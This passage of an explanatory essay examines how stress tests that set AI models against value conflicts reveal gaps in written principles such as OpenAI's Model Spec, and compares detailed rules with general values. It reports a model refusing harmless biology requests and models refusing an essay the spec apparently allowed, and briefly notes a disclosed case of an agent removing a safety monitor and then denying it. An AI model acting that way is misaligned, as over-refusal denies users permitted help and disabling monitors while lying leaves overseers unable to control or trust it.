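Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and an automated step matched every response to the scale. The researchers then calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each of the two values, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average. They used the larger standard deviation as the level of disagreement.

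In more than 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly, and in more than 70,000, most of the models diverged substantially. The researchers counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which means at least two models scored three or more points apart on a value. For example, if five models score 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, the standard deviation is about 2, but if they score 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3, it is about 0.5.

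Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement was related to the text of the Model Spec. They gave the spec to three models from different companies and had them judge the five OpenAI models' responses. A response passed if a majority of the judges found it compliant, and failed if a majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
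|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some pass and some fail | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The last row is the most informative. If the principles are clear and five models respond in very different ways, at least one response will probably comply. If all five fail, there may be no response that satisfies every principle. All five failed in 0.7% of the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed least and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most.

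### Contradictions, vague words and missing detail

Some of these failures came from a contradiction in the Model Spec, which told models to assume that users have good intentions but also to avoid giving information that could cause harm. When a request had both a legitimate research use and a dangerous one, a model violated one of these rules whether it helped or refused.

Other failures came from ambiguous wording. In one scenario, a user asked about charging different prices in regions with different incomes. One model's response emphasized fairness to poorer customers, and another's emphasized the market. Both responses broke the rule to take an objective point of view, although each made a reasonable case. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be no neutral position on such questions.

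The text also did not distinguish good responses from poor ones. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself while others only refused, but the judges passed them all.

The judges often disagreed about what the Model Spec required. Any two of them agreed on between 68% and 77% of responses. In one case, a user asked for a bank's exact method of assessing loan applications. The model replied that it had no access to any bank's formula and offered a simplified teaching example. Claude 4 Sonnet judged this compliant, but OpenAI's o3 judged it a violation because the model had not added that it was not a licensed financial professional. The Model Spec had a rule on regulated advice but did not make clear whether a teaching example counts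 as advice. Hart expected every general term to have borderline cases like this.

### Is the gap in the text or in the training?

Disagreement among models is evidence of a gap in the written principles, but it doesn't prove one, because models also differ in their training. Of the 12 models tested, only OpenAI's five were supposed to follow the Model Spec. Claude and Grok may respond differently just because Anthropic and xAI want their models to behave differently.

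Models from one company can also behave differently for reasons unrelated to the wording of its principles. Claude 4 Opus refused many harmless biology requests that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, including one for a study plan in synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to an extra safety filter that Anthropic added to Opus. OpenAI's models may differ partly because the company trained some of them before it wrote the rules in question.

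Another reason for caution is that in 77% of the scenarios that most divided OpenAI's models, some responses passed and others failed (middle row of the table). The text apparently allowed an acceptable response in these cases, so the failures may have occurred because some models followed the text badly, not because it was unclear.

The size of the effect also depends on the judges. If one judge's objection is enough to fail a response, the share of high-disagreement scenarios in which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. One of the judges, o3, was also one of the five models under test, and three of the paper's five authors had ties to Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. The best evidence that the method works is that the researchers found real problems in the text when they read individual cases. But thousands of the 70,000 scenarios could involve the same unclear sentence, so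 the number of scenarios doesn't measure the number of gaps.

Agreement among models is even weaker evidence that a text has no gaps. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues argue that this violated the Model Spec, which said that no topic was off limits and that models should present views from across the range of opinion. Their comparison with the tobacco company's business plan is debatable, because a business plan need not contain anything false, whereas this essay would have to misrepresent medical evidence. But the case exposes a tension between accuracy and openness to every view that a search for disagreement alone would have missed.

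Forcing a choice between two values can also create an apparent preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values and allowed them to answer "equal preference" or "depends". These two answers made up between 48% and 100% of responses, depending on the model. The stress test is less vulnerable to this problem because its models gave free-form responses. However, it still scored each response only on the two chosen values, even if a third consideration had determined the response.

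### Tests from 2026

OpenAI's own test instead starts from the text and checks whether models follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short prompts that cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. A grader model compares each response with the Model Spec and a short note on what compliance means in that case. GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec on 72% of the prompts, and GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest of the six models, complied on 89%.

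These figures measure how well models follow the text. The test is badly suited to finding missing clauses because every prompt tests an existing one. Most prompts are also simple, everyday requests. However, Guo and Wolfe write that the Model Spec should in theory be enough for the grader, but that adding the notes made the grades more accurate. So the text alone did not always lead the grader to the reading OpenAI intended.

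Even a perfectly clear text can't prevent every failure. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The Model Spec already had a rule against lying.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses disagreement between models to correct a written set of definitions. Models from several companies sort real conversations according to the definitions. When they disagree, an AI tool looks for the passage responsible and drafts a correction, which a person reviews. The models have to come from different companies because those from one family share biases, so their agreement would not show that the text is clear. The same objection applies to agreement between lists of principles whose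 writers have read each other's work.

### Detailed rules or general values?

Writers can respond to gaps by adding rules or by relying more on the reader's judgement. OpenAI moved some way towards judgement on 29 October 2026, when it reorganised the Model Spec under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired most of its detailed guidance on style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The stress test figures predate this revision and may not apply to the new text.

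The change is smaller than it sounds. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions line by line and finds that the chain of command is fundamentally the same and that the document still consists of principles and rules of action. OpenAI also limits how much judgement it asks the model to use. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as their decision.

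Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness because the stress test found most of the problems in difficult cases. He also objects that OpenAI dropped sections on loving humanity and being curious as if they were matters of style. Anyone who shortens a list of principles has to decide which entries are mere detail, and can lose a value by doing so.

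Anthropic relies more openly on judgement. According to Sibarium's *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'* (2026), the company chose to train Claude on an 84-page constitution meant to instil good judgement and ethical character, rather than hard-code a list of rules and decision procedures. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) emphasises that the constitution explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them. A reader who knows the reason for a rule can apply it to a case the rule's wording doesn't fit, as Fuller argued about the truck in the park.

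The main objection is that general values make behaviour harder to predict and check. OpenAI itself made this argument in March, seven months before its revision. If a model's only rule is to be helpful and safe, users can't tell whether a surprising refusal is a mistake or company policy, and the public has no specific written rules to challenge. Greater intelligence doesn't solve this problem, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how a model should trade one value against another. OpenAI concluded that clear rules become more important as models grow more capable, but that they would never cover everything that matters.

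The stress test gives each side some support. Detailed rules did not make behaviour predictable in hard cases, and judges who had the full text still disagreed about roughly a quarter to a third of the responses. But without the detail, they would have had even less guidance. Zhang and colleagues also cite Kyrychenko and others, who found that how well principles work depends on how abstract and specific they are, and that the pattern reverses after a model is fine-tuned. There may therefore be no level of detail that suits every model.

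Firm rules make most sense where a mistake would do severe harm and the forbidden act is easy to recognise, such as giving instructions for making a bomb. In other cases, writers probably achieve more by explaining the reasons for their values and giving difficult examples than by adding rules, as long as someone keeps testing how models apply those values.

### Testing lists meant for people

The method also works with human readers, on a smaller scale. The bank could write 30 cases in which two requirements conflict, such as a customer's request to delete records that an auditor needs, and have ten employees decide each one independently. The cases they disagree on would show where the list needs a priority rule or an example. The employees should come from different departments, since colleagues who work together may share blind spots.

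*Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) applies a related method to universities' rules on AI. It tests all of a university's relevant public documents together against scenarios in which AI becomes more capable step by step, and identifies the first step at which the documents no longer provide a complete response. This is a practical way to test how durable a list is, because it shows, before the technology arrives, where the list will fail.

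AI models could also help test lists written for people. Researchers could have models from several companies apply the EU assessment list to thousands of invented loan systems. If the models' answers differed on whether explaining a decision to "the users" includes explaining it to a refused applicant, the list's writers would know to clarify the word "users".

The percentages from the stress test describe particular models and one version of one document, so they can't be generalized to other models, versions or documents. A model's response to a text is also weak evidence of what an engineer will do with it. Engineers may understand a requirement perfectly but lack the time, money or authority to meet it, and no test of the wording would detect that.

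The case for relying on judgement is also weaker when people receive a list of principles without training. Anthropic can train Claude on the reasons behind its principles and check the results before releasing a model. The bank's data scientist may have to meet a deadline with only a copy of the EU Guidelines, so she has a greater need for detailed rules and worked examples.
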